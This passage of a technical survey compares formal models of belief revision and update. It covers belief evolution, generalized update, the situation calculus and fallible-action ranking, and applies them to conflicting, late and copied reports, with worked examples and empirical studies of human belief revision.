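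new rank of a world = the lowest old rank of any world that the action turns into it.

Suppose the manager believes that the table is in office 1, and the porters then move everything in office 1 to storage.

| Where the table is | Rank before the move | Rank after the move |
|---|---|---|
| office 1 | 0 | impossible |
| office 2 | 1 | 1 |
| canteen | 2 | 2 |
| storage | 3 | 0 |

If the manager finds that the table is not in storage, he concludes that it is in office 2 and was there before the move. If he had kept only the belief "the table is in storage", he would have no reason to prefer office 2 to office 1, which the porters have just emptied.

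The rule has to use the lowest rank among an outcome's starting worlds. Hunter and Delgrande's definition makes one outcome at least as plausible as another if *some* starting world for the first ranks at least as high as some starting world for the second. In the example, that would tie storage with office 2, because a table that was in storage all along had rank 3. The manager would then not expect to find the table in storage. Boutilier's earlier model uses the lowest rank and avoids this problem.

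An agent can therefore take turns after all, provided that it updates the order and not just the beliefs at the top of it.

### When observations conflict

Suppose the agent dips the paper and sees that it is white, then looks again in better light and sees that it is blue. Nothing happened between the two looks, so no starting world is consistent with both observations. Hunter and Delgrande assign each observation a reliability score. The agent discards observations, preferring to keep the more reliable ones, until the rest are consistent with each other and with its actions. This is discrimin merging, applied to observations from different times.

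| More reliable look | Final beliefs |
|---|---|
| the first (white) | plain white paper, contents unknown |
| the second (blue) | blue litmus paper and a base |
| neither | one of the three worlds above |

In the last case, two ways of restoring consistency are equally good. Hunter and Delgrande suggest that a cautious agent keep every starting state that either one leads to.

Hunter and Delgrande rank observations by recency for most of their paper, but they describe this as a convention that simplifies the presentation and mention the objections of Delgrande and colleagues. If the agent performs no actions, belief evolution with this ranking is the same as lexicographic revision.

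An observation that adds nothing when it arrives can matter later. In one example, an agent believes that a bird is red, observes that it is black, and then observes that it is red or yellow. Under the recency rule, it discards "black" and returns to its belief that the bird is red. If the agent also learns between these two observations that the bird is yellow or black, this adds nothing at the time, because it already believes that the bird is black. But when it later discards "black", only yellow fits both remaining observations, so it concludes that the bird is yellow.

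Discarding whole observations causes the same kind of problem as the report about the adder and the multiplier. Suppose the paper has a printed mark that identifies it as litmus paper, and after dipping it the agent stores "white litmus paper" as one observation. No starting world leads to white litmus paper after dipping, so by P2 the agent discards the observation and believes that the paper is red or blue, even though it sees a white sheet.

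Repetition also makes no difference under this rule, whereas the caretaker's repeated reports gradually changed the manager's mind. Delgrande models a similar gradual change with probabilities in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Noisy Sensors*. If a sensor is right 80% of the time and the agent starts with no opinion, one reading that a light is on raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. However, that model covers only a static world without actions.

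### Generalized update: explaining an observation

Unlike Hunter and Delgrande's agent, which knows everything that has happened, Boutilier's often has to infer what happened from what it observes. In one of his examples, a warehouse agent believes that it is snowing on Route 1 and expects the trucks to be late, but then one arrives on time. Either the driver got through the snow quickly or it did not snow. If the second explanation is more plausible, the agent should expect the other trucks to be on time too.

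An explanation in this model has three parts: a starting world, an event and an outcome of that event. Each part has a rank, as in a ranking function, and

rank of an explanation = rank of the starting world + rank of the event in that world + rank of the outcome.

The agent considers every explanation that makes the observation true and believes whatever holds at the end of the lowest-ranked ones.

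In Boutilier's main example, a woman believes that she left her book on the patio (rank 0), though she may have left it inside (rank 1). Then either nothing happens (rank 0), it rains (rank 1) or the sprinkler comes on (rank 2). The outcome of each event is certain. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass, but only rain wets a book on the patio.

| Where the book was | Event | Total rank | Grass | Book |
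|---|---|---|---|---|
| patio | nothing | 0 | dry | dry |
| patio | rain | 1 | wet | wet |
| inside | nothing | 1 | dry | dry |
| patio | sprinkler | 2 | wet | dry |
| inside | rain | 2 | wet | dry |
| inside | sprinkler | 3 | wet | dry |

If she sees only that the grass is wet, rain is the best explanation, so she believes her book is wet. If she also learns that the book is dry, two explanations tie at rank 2, and she no longer knows where she left it. If the sprinkler had rank 3, she would conclude that the book had been inside all along.

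Boutilier's version of the litmus test also allows the test to fail. The paper starts out yellow and turns red in an acid, blue in a base and green in kryptonite. A failed test also turns it green. Kryptonite in the beaker has rank *r*, and a failed test has rank *g*. An agent that sees green paper believes that the test failed if *g* is smaller than *r*, and that the beaker contains kryptonite if *r* is smaller. The same comparison applies in Hunter and Delgrande's example, where the paper stays white. Their answer, that it was never litmus paper, is right if a failed test is less plausible than a mix-up over the paper.

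Boutilier proves that choosing the best explanation of an observation gives the same beliefs as applying the possible events to the whole ranking of worlds and then revising by the observation. This method reduces to AGM revision when no event can change the world, and to update from an unranked belief state when the ranking of starting worlds only separates the possible from the impossible.

Not all of the update postulates hold in the general model. U2, under which a report that the agent already believes changes nothing, holds only if "nothing happened" is always the single most plausible event. Boutilier considers this assumption too strong for a general rule, and it fails in the earlier coin toss example.

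### The situation calculus: fixed ranks and refuted histories

The situation calculus is a logical language for describing actions. A situation is a starting state plus the full list of actions performed since. In *Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, Shapiro, Pagnucco and colleagues give every initial situation a plausibility rank, and each later situation inherits the rank of the one it came from. The ranks never change. When the agent uses a sensor, it permanently drops every situation in which the sensor would have given a different reading. The agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible situations that remain.

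Their example has two rooms, each with a light. The agent is in room 2 and both lights are on, but it starts with these ranks:

- rank 0: it is in room 1 and the light there is off
- rank 1: it is in room 1 and the light there is on
- rank 2: it is in room 2 and the light there is on, while the light in room 1 may be on or off.

| Step | Reading | Situations dropped | What the agent now believes |
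|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | it is in room 1, where the light is off |
| check the light | on | rank 0 | it is in room 1, where the light is on |
| check the room | not room 1 | rank 1 | it is in room 2, with no opinion about the light in room 1 |
| go to the other room | | none | it is in room 1, with no opinion about the light there |
| check the light | on | those with room 1's light off | it is in room 1, where the light is on |

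Moving between rooms is an update and each sensor reading is a revision, but one mechanism handles both. Each situation includes its history, so the agent can also tell a mistake from a change. After the second reading, it believes it was wrong to think it was in room 1, and after moving, it believes it has left room 2.

Shapiro and colleagues discuss an example, which they credit to James Delgrande, where fixed ranks seem too rigid. A cat at home is most plausibly asleep, but after somebody phones the house, it is most plausibly awake, so it seems that the call must change the ranks. They reply that the call wakes the cat only if another condition holds, such as the ringer being loud. If the cat is asleep and the ringer is loud in the most plausible initial situations, the agent believes that the cat is asleep before the call and awake after it. If the agent learns before calling that the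 ringer is on low, it expects the cat to stay asleep. This reply works, but the designer has to think of the ringer in advance.

Changing the ranks of situations has caused problems with beliefs about beliefs. Under one scheme, an agent could believe that a light was off and also predict that it would believe the light was on after checking. Fang and Liu (2013), in *Multiagent Knowledge and Belief Change in the Situation Calculus*, nevertheless let the order over situations change with every action, and report that their framework satisfies most of the classical postulates for revision and update.

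Hunter and Delgrande prove that the situation calculus account is an instance of belief evolution when each world has exactly one initial situation. An agent whose ranks never change is always revising its starting beliefs. For this reason, they do not consider it a defect that sensing in this account violates some AGM postulates, which were never meant for a mixture of acting and sensing.

*Specifying Plausibility Levels for Iterated Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2018) shows how a later observation can overturn the explanation of an earlier one. An agent expects a light to be on. It knows that the light is on exactly when the switch is up and the bulb has not burnt out, and it considers a burnt-out bulb less plausible than a switch that is down. When it sees that the light is off, it concludes that the switch is down. It then flips the switch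 up, but the light is still off, so the bulb must have burnt out. Because a burnt-out bulb also explains the first observation, the agent no longer has any reason to think that the switch was ever down.

Ranking every initial situation is tedious, so Klassen and colleagues instead have the designer list what would be abnormal, such as a burnt-out bulb. The agent then prefers situations with fewer or less serious abnormalities.

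Klassen and colleagues use the same device for events that the agent does not see. In 2004, Shapiro and Pagnucco extended the original account to such events by having the agent assume that, other things being equal, as few of them as possible had occurred. Klassen and colleagues give two cases where counting events is not enough. If the ground is wet, a shower and a flood each count as one event, but the shower is far more plausible. If somebody left money in the street, the smallest number of events is none, yet most people would expect the money to be gone. In their version, unclaimed money in the street is abnormal and a theft ends the abnormality, so the agent believes that somebody has taken the money.

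### What each method stores and trusts

| | Belief evolution | Generalized update | Situation calculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stores | its starting order, every action, and every observation with its reliability | ranks for all worlds, events and outcomes | the ranks of the initial situations, which of them it has ruled out, and its actions |
| It treats as infallible | its record of actions and their effects | the observation, and the ranks of events and outcomes | its sensors, and its record of actions and their effects |
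| A hard case | an action that failed | an event that is commoner than its rank implies | two readings that contradict each other |

Suppose the porters went to the wrong floor and never touched office 1. The manager walks in and sees the table there. Under belief evolution, no starting world leads to a table in office 1 after the porters have cleared it, so by P2 he must ignore what he sees and believe that the table is in storage. Hunter and Delgrande accept that a realistic agent should weigh the chance of a failed action against the chance of a bad observation. Generalized update handles this case if "the porters leave the table behind" is one of the ranked outcomes.

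Suppose the woman with the book learns on seven mornings in a row that the sprinkler wet the grass. Under generalized update, rain still has the lower rank on the eighth morning, so when she sees wet grass, she again believes that her book is soaked. Boutilier leaves the question of how an agent should revise its beliefs about events to later work. He also leaves open how to treat long sequences, which an agent may have to rank as a whole, as in the story of the borrowed car.

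In the situation calculus account, if an agent gets the reading "the light is on" and then "the light is off", although nothing has changed, it rules out every situation it considered possible. It then believes every statement, and no later action can repair this. *Belief change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus* (Ma, Liu and Miller, 2012) extends the account so that the agent can still identify the actual situation, as long as there are not too many noisy readings for each accurate one.

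An agent whose observations are always right can save storage by carrying the plausibility order forward and deleting the history, but it loses some knowledge of the past. After the porters' move, the order contains a single entry for "the table is in storage", whether the table came from office 1 or had been in storage for years. To say where the table was yesterday, the manager needs the old order and the list of moves, or a knowledge base with dated sentences.

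## When a newer report from a weaker source should win

Belief evolution treats the record of actions as infallible, so it cannot weigh the chance that an action failed against the chance that an observation was mistaken. *Belief Change in the Context of Fallible Actions and Observations* (Hunter and Delgrande, 2006) describes a model without this restriction. It measures how surprising mistakes and changes are on the same scale, so it can be used to compare an old report from a good source with a new report from a weaker one.

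### One scale for actions and observations

The agent starts with a ranking function over worlds, which represents its initial beliefs. For each later step it has two more. One ranks the actions that might have happened, and the other ranks the worlds according to what the agent then observed or heard. A history is a sequence of worlds and actions in which each action leads from one world to the next, and

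surprise of a history = the sum of the ranks of all its worlds and actions.

The agent believes whatever is true at the end of the least surprising histories.

In Hunter and Delgrande's example, Bob leaves a cookie on his desk and expects nobody to touch it. He knows that Alice is at the desk at time 1 and Eve at time 2. Trent, whom Bob considers honest, then tells him that somebody has bitten it. Alice is a close friend who has shared cookies with Bob before, so a bite by her would surprise him less than one by Eve.

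| What happened | Total surprise |
|---|---|
| Alice bit the cookie at time 1 | 1 |
| Eve bit the cookie at time 2 | 2 |
| Nobody bit the cookie, and Trent is wrong | 9 |
| The cookie already had a bite in it when Bob left | 9 |

Bob concludes that Alice did it, although Trent never mentioned her. If a false report from Trent had rank 0, Bob would ignore Trent and still believe the cookie was whole.

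Hunter and Delgrande (2015), in *Belief Change with Uncertain Action Histories*, use a lamp to show how an agent can resolve a conflict by rejecting the information it is least sure of. The agent believes that a lamp was on and that somebody then toggled the switch, but the lamp still appears to be on. If the agent is least sure of its starting belief, it concludes that the lamp was off at first. If it is least sure of what it saw, it concludes that the lamp is now off. If it is least sure of the action, it concludes that the toggle failed.

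Revision and update are both special cases of this model. If nothing has happened since the agent last formed its beliefs, a sufficiently strong observation produces an AGM revision. If an action is followed by an uninformative observation, the agent only works out the action's effects, as in update. Weights determine how much recency counts. If the agent multiplies the ranks of observations by weights that double at each step, each new observation outweighs all earlier ones of the same strength combined.

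### The rule for two conflicting reports

The rule below is an illustration that applies this model to the simplest conflict, and Hunter and Delgrande do not state it themselves. An old report puts the table in office 1 and a new report puts it in office 2. Suppose that these are the only two places it could be. Let *a* be the surprise of the old report being false, *c* the surprise of the table having moved since, and *n* the surprise of the new report being false. There are four possible histories:

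| Table at the time of the old report | Table at the time of the new report | What this requires | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| office 1 | office 1 | The new report is false. | *n* |
| office 1 | office 2 | The table has moved. | *c* |
| office 2 | office 2 | The old report is false. | *a* |
| office 2 | office 1 | Both reports are false and the table has moved. | *a* + *c* + *n* |

The bottom row never has a lower total than the other three, so the manager can ignore it. The new report is true in the two middle rows. He should therefore

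believe the new report if *n* is greater than the smaller of *a* and *c*.

If *n* is less than both *a* and *c*, he should keep his old belief, and if *n* equals the smaller of them, he should have no opinion. When he believes the new report, he should conclude that he was wrong if *a* is smaller than *c*, and that the situation changed if *c* is smaller than *a*.

If the table cannot have moved, *c* is unlimited. The manager then compares only *a* and *n*, and should believe the more reliable source, whichever report came first. This is the static case in which Delgrande and colleagues recommend merging by reliability grade. If tables move so often that a move would be no surprise, *c* is 0, and the manager should believe the newer report as long as it would be at least slightly surprising for that report to be false.

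The new source is the weaker one if *n* is less than *a*. Its report can then win only if *c* is less than *n*, and therefore also less than *a*. So a weaker source can persuade the manager that the table has moved, but never that the better source was wrong.

For example, suppose *a* is 5 and *n* is 2. The manager should believe the new report if the reports concern a table that the porters often move, with *c* at 1, but keep his old belief if they concern a safe bolted to the floor, with *c* at 8. Raising *a* from 5 to 50 wouldn't change either answer, because even a perfect record of where the table was last year doesn't show that it is still there.

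How surprising a change is also depends on its direction. An older report that a person is alive and a newer report that the person has died can easily both be true, but a dead person cannot come back to life. A person's place of birth never changes, so when two reports about it conflict, being newer does not by itself make one more credible.

When there are more than two possibilities, both reports can be wrong. In an example from Hunter and Delgrande, Bob receives a gift he thinks is worth about $7. He glances at the receipt and thinks it says $3, but a 3 looks much like an 8, so it may say $8.

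| Price | Rank from Bob's estimate | Rank from the receipt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| $6 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Bob concludes that the gift cost $8. He can reach this result only if each report comes with ranks for the plausible alternatives to what it states, not just a single reliability score.

### The same rule with probabilities

Let *p* be the probability that the old source is right and *q* the probability that the new one is. Let *h* be the probability that the table has changed offices by the time of the new report. Suppose the two offices were equally likely before either report, and mistakes and moves are independent of one another.

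Before the new report arrives, the probability that the table is in office 1 is

*o* = *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*h* = *p* − *h*(2*p* − 1).

The first term covers a correct old report with no move since. The second covers a mistaken one followed by a move into office 1. The new report makes office 2 more likely than office 1 if

*q*(1 − *o*) > (1 − *q*)*o*, which simplifies to *q* > *o*.

The manager should therefore believe the new report if its source is more accurate than the old report has become with age. When *p* is greater than one half, this means

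*h* > (*p* − *q*) / (2*p* − 1).

If the old source is 95% accurate and the new source is 70% accurate, the new source should win only if the probability of a change is above 0.25 / 0.90, or about 0.278.

To turn this into a length of time, suppose the table has a 2% chance each month of switching offices, in either direction. After *m* months, the probability that it is in the other office is

*h* = (1 − 0.96^*m*) / 2.

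This is less than 2% times the number of months, because a table that switches twice is back where it started.

| Months between the reports | Probability that the table has changed offices | Probability of office 1 before the new report | Probability of office 2 after the new report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 95.0% | 10.9% |
| 6 | 10.9% | 85.2% | 28.8% |
| 12 | 19.4% | 77.6% | 40.3% |
| 20 | 27.9% | 69.9% | 50.1% |
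| 36 | 38.5% | 60.4% | 60.5% |

The weaker source's newer report should win after about 20 months. At that point, a correct old report followed by a move is about seven times as likely as a mistaken old report with no move. But the two offices are still almost equally likely, so the manager should go and look if the answer matters.

A more accurate old source would delay this only a little. If the inventory had been 100% accurate, the threshold would have been 0.30, which takes about 22 months to reach. The new source's accuracy matters much more. If that source were only 55% accurate, the threshold would be 0.444, and the manager would have to wait about 54 months.

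If the two sources are equally accurate, and better than chance, the threshold is zero, so the newer report is more likely to be right whenever the probability of change is above zero and below one half. (Above one half, the old report would be evidence that the table is now in office 2, so the reports would no longer conflict.) But the advantage can be tiny. If both sources are 70% accurate and the reports are a month apart, the newer one has only a 51% chance of being right.

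Ranks and probabilities can lead to different answers. The ranking model compares the least surprising history for each conclusion, whereas probability theory adds up all the histories that lead to the same conclusion. With the 95% and 70% sources and a 29% chance of change, the most likely single history is that the table stayed in office 1 and the new report is false. But the two histories in which the table is now in office 2 are together slightly more likely than the two in which it is in office 1. The manager would keep his old belief if he used the ranking model, but give it up if he added the probabilities.

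Choosing the ranks badly causes a larger error. Hunter and Delgrande suggest deriving them from probabilities by writing the probabilities as fractions with their least common denominator and subtracting each numerator from it. The least likely option gets the denominator itself as its rank. They say that the history with the lowest total is then always the most probable one, but this is not true in general. Suppose one clerk's evidence makes office 1 60% likely and office 2 40%, a second clerk's makes them 49% and 51%, and the table cannot have moved:

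| Office | Product of the probabilities | Sum of the ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 × 0.49 = 0.294 | 2 + 100 = 102 |
| 2 | 0.40 × 0.51 = 0.204 | 5 + 49 = 54 |

Office 1 is more probable, but office 2 has the lower total. This method gives the second clerk's evidence much more weight because the fractions have a larger denominator, even though that clerk is almost undecided. Using the negative logarithm of each probability as its rank avoids the problem, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities.

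### Reports that arrive late

The probability of a change depends on how much time passed between the moments the two reports describe. A knowledge base therefore needs valid times to apply the rule, and recording times cannot replace them. Jensen and colleagues call a database table with both kinds of time a bitemporal relation, and one with neither a snapshot relation. *Temporal Features in SQL:2011* (Kulkarni and Michels, 2012) describes the temporal features in the 2011 edition of the database language SQL.

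A program that follows a "last write wins" policy keeps the value it received most recently. The policy fails when an old report arrives late. Suppose an inventory lists the table in office 1 at month 0, and a barcode scan records it in office 2 at month 24. A letter arriving in month 25 reports that the table was in office 1 at month 18. All three sources are 95% accurate, and the table switches offices at the same rate as before.

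The letter does not contradict the scan, because the table had six months to move between the two sightings. The letter lowers the probability that the table was in office 2 at month 24 from 90% to 73%, so the manager should still believe the scan. A last-write-wins rule would instead change the table's recorded location back to office 1.

A report that arrives late can still be a good reason to reject a newer one. If the scan were only 70% accurate, the manager would have given office 2 a probability of 54% before the letter arrived. The letter shows that the table was probably still in office 1 at month 18, which leaves much less time for a move and lowers the probability of office 2 to 25%. The last-write-wins rule also gives office 1, but only by luck, because it would give that answer however accurate the scan was.

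Hunter and Delgrande (2015) call it artificial to assume that new information always concerns the latest moment. In their method, an agent can add a constraint about an earlier action or state and then find the least surprising histories that satisfy it. The constraint is absolute, so the method suits a late report only if the agent is certain of it. Otherwise, the agent can add the report's ranks to the ranks for the moment the report describes.

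*A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (Bezerra and Yamazaki, 2026) specifies similar records for teams of robots and sensors. Each report has a source, a claimed value, a confidence, an event time, an arrival time and a "state epoch", which shows which state of the world the report describes. A delayed report still counts if it concerns the current epoch but is stale if it concerns an earlier one.

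With epochs, the manager doesn't have to estimate the probability of a change, but somebody has to know when a new epoch began. If the porters log every move, he can discard all sightings from before the latest move. Otherwise, he has to gradually reduce the weight he gives old sightings, as in the table of months.

Bezerra and Yamazaki also distinguish a report's confidence from its source's reliability, and combine them as follows:

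effective accuracy = 0.5 + (confidence − 0.5) × reliability.

A report made with 90% confidence by a source of reliability 0.5 therefore has an effective accuracy of 70%. If the source's reliability is 0, the effective accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss, regardless of the confidence attached to the report.

### Copies that look like confirmation

Several weak reports can together outweigh a stronger belief, as the caretaker's repeated reports did. In another of Hunter and Delgrande's examples, Bob thinks he turned off his office lamp. Alice and Eve each tell him it is still on, and he changes his mind only after hearing both.

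This is reasonable if both women saw the lamp. If Eve is only repeating what Alice told her, Bob has just one observation and should not change his mind. A knowledge base that cannot tell these cases apart will count the same evidence twice.

If other people repeat the new report and the manager treats every repetition as an independent sighting, the effect on the two-report rule is large. The figures below again assume that the old source is 95% accurate, the new one is 70% accurate and the table has a 2% chance of switching each month.

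| Times the manager counts the new report | Apparent accuracy | Months before it beats the old report |
|---|---|---|
| once | 70.0% | 20 |
| twice | 84.5% | 7 |
| three times | 92.7% | 2 |
| four times | 96.7% | 0 |

With three copies, the weak report wins immediately, even if the table cannot have moved. Its actual accuracy is still 70%.

Copying can also make old information look new. Suppose a colleague looks up the table in the two-year-old inventory and emails the manager today to say that it is in office 1. The email has a new recording time and a new author, but the observation behind it is two years old. A last-write-wins rule would let the email replace last week's sighting, and a program that counts reports would treat it as independent confirmation of the inventory.

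To avoid this, the knowledge base needs to record where each report came from. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, has a standard for such records. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing a piece of data. Four of the standard's relations are especially useful here:

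- **Attribution** links a report to whoever is responsible for it.
- **Quotation** links a copy, whole or partial, to the original.
- **Revision** links a revised version to the version before it.
- **Primary source** links a report to earlier material by someone with direct experience of the subject.

The standard illustrates the last relation with Charles Joseph Minard's 1869 map of Napoleon's 1812 march into Russia. Minard probably relied on the journal of a pharmacist who served with the army. A historian who finds the same fact in the map and the journal should therefore not count them as two independent sources.

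A revision link does not show why somebody revised a report. A new version of the inventory may correct a typing error or record that the table has moved. The manager needs the entries' valid times to tell which, so provenance records cannot replace valid times.

Using a document is also different from copying it. PROV-DM gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the finished painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a caretaker may read the inventory to learn which table to look for, then go and see where it is. His report is still a new observation, unless the inventory influenced what he thought he saw.

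Users of the standard must decide when one thing derives from another. The standard can represent that the colleague's email quotes the inventory, but somebody has to enter that fact. It also lets users record who supplied a set of provenance records and when, so an agent can judge whether to trust those records too.

Once the links are available, the agent should count distinct observations instead of reports. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace every report back to the observations it rests on and combine these into a set, so an observation counts once however many reports repeat it. They use the result as the correct answer when testing whether repetition misleads language models.

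Two distinct observations can still overlap as evidence if they come from the same source. Huang and colleagues start by treating every level of accuracy as equally likely for each source, then learn from its record of right and wrong answers. For a source with a record of *r* right and *w* wrong, the probability that its next observation is right is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *w* + 2).

Suppose each source has been right twice and never wrong, and the manager considers the two offices equally likely. A single report of office 2 makes office 2 three times as likely as office 1. Further reports of office 2 at the same moment have these effects:

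| Evidence for office 2 | Odds in favour of office 2 |
|---|---|
| one observation | 3 to 1 |
| one observation and a copy of it | 3 to 1 |
| two observations by the same source | 6 to 1 |
| one observation by each of two sources | 9 to 1 |

Two observations from the same source count for less than one observation from each of two sources because the manager is unsure how reliable the source is. If it is less reliable than its short record suggests, both of its observations become doubtful.

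### How far to trust the numbers

The rule depends on estimates, and the change rate is easy to overestimate. Suppose a 95% accurate clerk checks the table every month, and the table never moves. If the clerk's mistakes are independent, two successive checks will still disagree 9.5% of the time. A manager who counts every disagreement as a move would conclude that the table moves about once every ten months.

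Checks of the same moment can separate mistakes from moves. If two equally accurate people look at the table at the same time, any disagreement must be a mistake. Let *e* be how often such checks disagree, and *d* how often checks a month apart disagree. The monthly probability of a switch is then

*h* = (*d* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

With *e* at 9.5% and *d* at 11.1%, the table has about a 2% chance of switching each month. Most disagreements between monthly checks therefore come from mistakes. Estimating that chance requires many checks, because a small error in *d* or *e* greatly changes the gap between them.

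The waiting time is sensitive to the estimates. The table below changes one estimate at a time from the original example, in which the weaker source wins after about 20 months.

| Changed estimate | Months before the weaker source wins |
|---|---|
| The table has a 1% chance of switching each month | about 40 |
| The table has a 4% chance of switching each month | about 10 |
| The new source is 65% accurate | about 27 |
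| The new source is 75% accurate | about 14 |

If the manager's 70% accuracy estimate for the new source is based only on seven correct cases out of ten, the formula from Huang and colleagues gives 67% instead, and the wait becomes about 24 months. With so few cases, the difference between 65% and 75% accuracy could easily be chance. The rule is most useful when the answer is clear under any reasonable estimate, as with a bolted safe or a trolley that people move every day.

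A constant change rate can also be wrong, since tables may stay put for years and then all move during a renovation. Hunter and Delgrande accept that actions often depend on one another in practice, but the basic version of their model ranks the actions at each moment separately, so it cannot represent one action making another likely to follow. If porters who clear office 1 usually go on to clear office 2, the manager needs a ranking of whole histories.

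Correlated mistakes make agreement between two reports less convincing, but when the reports conflict, they can make a change more likely. Suppose the same clerk makes both reports, with a 70% chance of reading the two door numbers correctly every time and a 30% chance of confusing them every time. The clerk would give the same answer twice if the table had stayed still, so two different answers prove that it moved. The newer report then has a 70% chance of being right, compared with 51% when the mistakes were independent and the reports were a month apart.

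The clerk's two reports would look the same in either case, so the manager would need other evidence, such as a barcode scan, to tell which kind of mistake the clerk makes. Hunter and Delgrande note that it is often unclear in practice whether a conflict comes from an unseen action or a mistaken belief. A knowledge base can repeat the calculation when better estimates arrive only if it has kept both reports, with their dates and sources.

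## What studies of people and agent memories show

The examples so far show the conclusions each method leads to. Experiments can show what people do with conflicting information, and how often a program using one of these methods is right.

### What people give up

*How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with people recruited online. In each problem, participants read at least one general rule and a fact about a particular case, then new information that contradicted what these implied. For instance, they read that worried people find it hard to concentrate and that a certain person is worried, then learned that this person was concentrating without difficulty.

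| Experiment | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | Explain the contradiction in their own words | 83% of answers implied changing or dropping a rule, and 17% a fact |
| 2 | 60 | Revise the beliefs after reading an explanation from a source described as trustworthy | 86% of answers changed a rule or more than two statements, and 14% changed only facts |
| 3 | 60 | Do the same, with each rule split into four statements about particular cases | 67% of answers changed more statements than consistency required |

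The percentages leave out the 11% to 13% of answers that the researchers could not classify. In the third experiment, participants changed more statements than necessary. They changed an average of 2.1 in the simplest problems and 2.9 in the next simplest, when one change would have been enough, and 3.8 in the hardest, when two would have been enough.

Vasileiou and colleagues call dropping a rule "non-minimal" because a rule contains more information than a single fact. But dropping the rule is the smaller change under Dalal's operator, which counts how many basic sentences change truth value. The agent initially believes "worried and not concentrating". Changing only the second part keeps the fact and breaks the rule, while keeping the rule requires changing both parts. The first two experiments therefore fit Dalal's idea of minimal change quite well.

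The third experiment is harder to reconcile with minimal change, but its participants had also read an explanation, such as that people who cope well can concentrate despite their worries. The explanation is a reason to doubt every statement that came from the rule, including those the news did not contradict.

In *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, Elio and Pelletier (1997) found that people give up rules more readily than facts. In their first experiment, 120 students at the University of Alberta chose between ready-made answers to puzzles about meaningless symbols or alien ruins. In 22% of the choices, students kept the rule and gave up the fact. In another experiment, which used everyday stories, 35 students gave up the rule in 82% of their choices on one type of problem.

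The instructions may partly explain this preference. Elio and Pelletier told the students that the first sentences contained no mistakes, that the later information was also true, and that the world had not changed. This ruled out all three explanations the manager considered for a conflict. A student who took the instructions seriously could do little except treat the rule as a rule of thumb with exceptions.

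*The Effect of Syntactic Form on Simple Belief Revisions and Updates* (Elio and Pelletier, 1994) appears to report the same 120 students' answers as the later paper, so the two should not count as separate evidence. The earlier paper quotes a further instruction saying that the later information was no more reliable than the earlier. But students could only choose answers that accepted the later information. Vasileiou and colleagues also designed their problems so that participants would accept the new information. Neither team therefore tested the success postulate, or whether people prefer the newest report when they are free to reject it.

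The students also solved problems without a contradiction. In some, the initial belief was that *p* is true if and only if *q* is, and the students then learned *p*. About 72% concluded *q*, compared with 98% in an earlier study that presented the problem as plain deduction. When Elio and Pelletier worded the belief as "both are true or both are false" and set it in a science-fiction story, 44% concluded *q*. The students who did not conclude *q* missed a consequence that R2 requires. The wording also seems to have affected the answers, although R4 and U4 require logically equivalent wordings to give the same result.

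### Whether people see an error or a change

Despite its title, the 1997 paper does not directly test whether people treat a contradiction as an error or a change, because the students knew the world had stayed the same. In its fourth experiment, which comes closest, the same 120 students began with beliefs such as "*p*, *q*, *r* and *s* are all true or all false", and learned that *p* is true and that *r* and *s* are false.

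Under Dalal's revision, the agent concludes that *q* is false, because starting from "all false" requires one change and starting from "all true" requires two. Under Winslett's update, the agent updates each starting world separately and leaves *q* undecided. In the experiment, 94% of students also left *q* undecided. On four of the five problems, the most common answer matched Winslett's update.

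On all five problems, the popular answer also just repeated the report, so these results do not show that people update. On the remaining problem, the students believed *p* and *q* and then learned that they were not both true. Dalal's and Winslett's methods both conclude that exactly one is false, but 88% of students left open the possibility that both were false. This agrees with Herzig and Rifi's objection to turning "or" into "one or the other but not both".

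Elio and Pelletier say that virtually nobody followed any of four definitions of minimal change on all five problems. But their percentages imply that at least 39% of the students followed Weber's definition on all five, which gives the report itself as the answer every time.

Elio and Pelletier suspected that some students had treated the task as an update and replaced their old beliefs. Winslett's update would keep old beliefs that the change did not affect. In a fifth experiment, they told 43 new students to consider both sets of information and gave them more answers to choose from. The share who repeated the report fell to between 21% and 58%, depending on the problem. Between 30% and 51% chose an answer that marked most or all of the conflicting sentences as uncertain.

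In *An Empirical Investigation for Patterns of Belief Change in Human Reasoning*, Baker (2022) tested the postulates of belief revision and belief update. Baker split each postulate into premises and a conclusion, translated them into English and asked people to judge how plausible each part was. The answers tended to be consistent with both sets of postulates, so they do not show which operation people use, or when. People may also find the premises and the conclusion plausible separately without accepting that the conclusion follows from the premises.

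### Trust in the speaker

Ann Wolf, Susann Rieger and Markus Knauff published an experiment in 2012 that varied who stated a rule. *Latest results* (2013), a page of research news, gives one of their problems, in which the rule is that if Chris goes to work, he will take the car, and the other two statements are that he goes to work and that he does not take the car. People believed the rule less when it came from someone in an occupation they distrusted, such as a used-car salesman or an estate agent, than when it came from a pilot or a firefighter.

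This is evidence that people let reliability affect which belief they give up. But a job title conveys a stereotype, not a record of past accuracy, so the result doesn't show that they judged the speakers' reliability correctly. Elio and Pelletier also mention later experiments in which people's attachment to an "if" sentence depended on whether it expressed a cause, a promise or a definition.

### Why habits do not settle what is rational

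People can revise their beliefs badly. In one problem of the fifth experiment, students believed *p*, *q* and *r*, and then learned that *p* was either the only false statement or the only true one. In both cases *q* and *r* have the same truth value. Students could have given an answer that preserved this link, but 46% lost it by marking all three statements as uncertain.

A habit that breaks a postulate may still be sensible, because participants know that everyday rules have exceptions and that an experimenter's sentences may be unreliable, even if the problem does not mention it. To judge the habit, we would have to compare the beliefs it produces with the truth, which is impossible when the problem is invented, such as one about which alien ruins have force fields.

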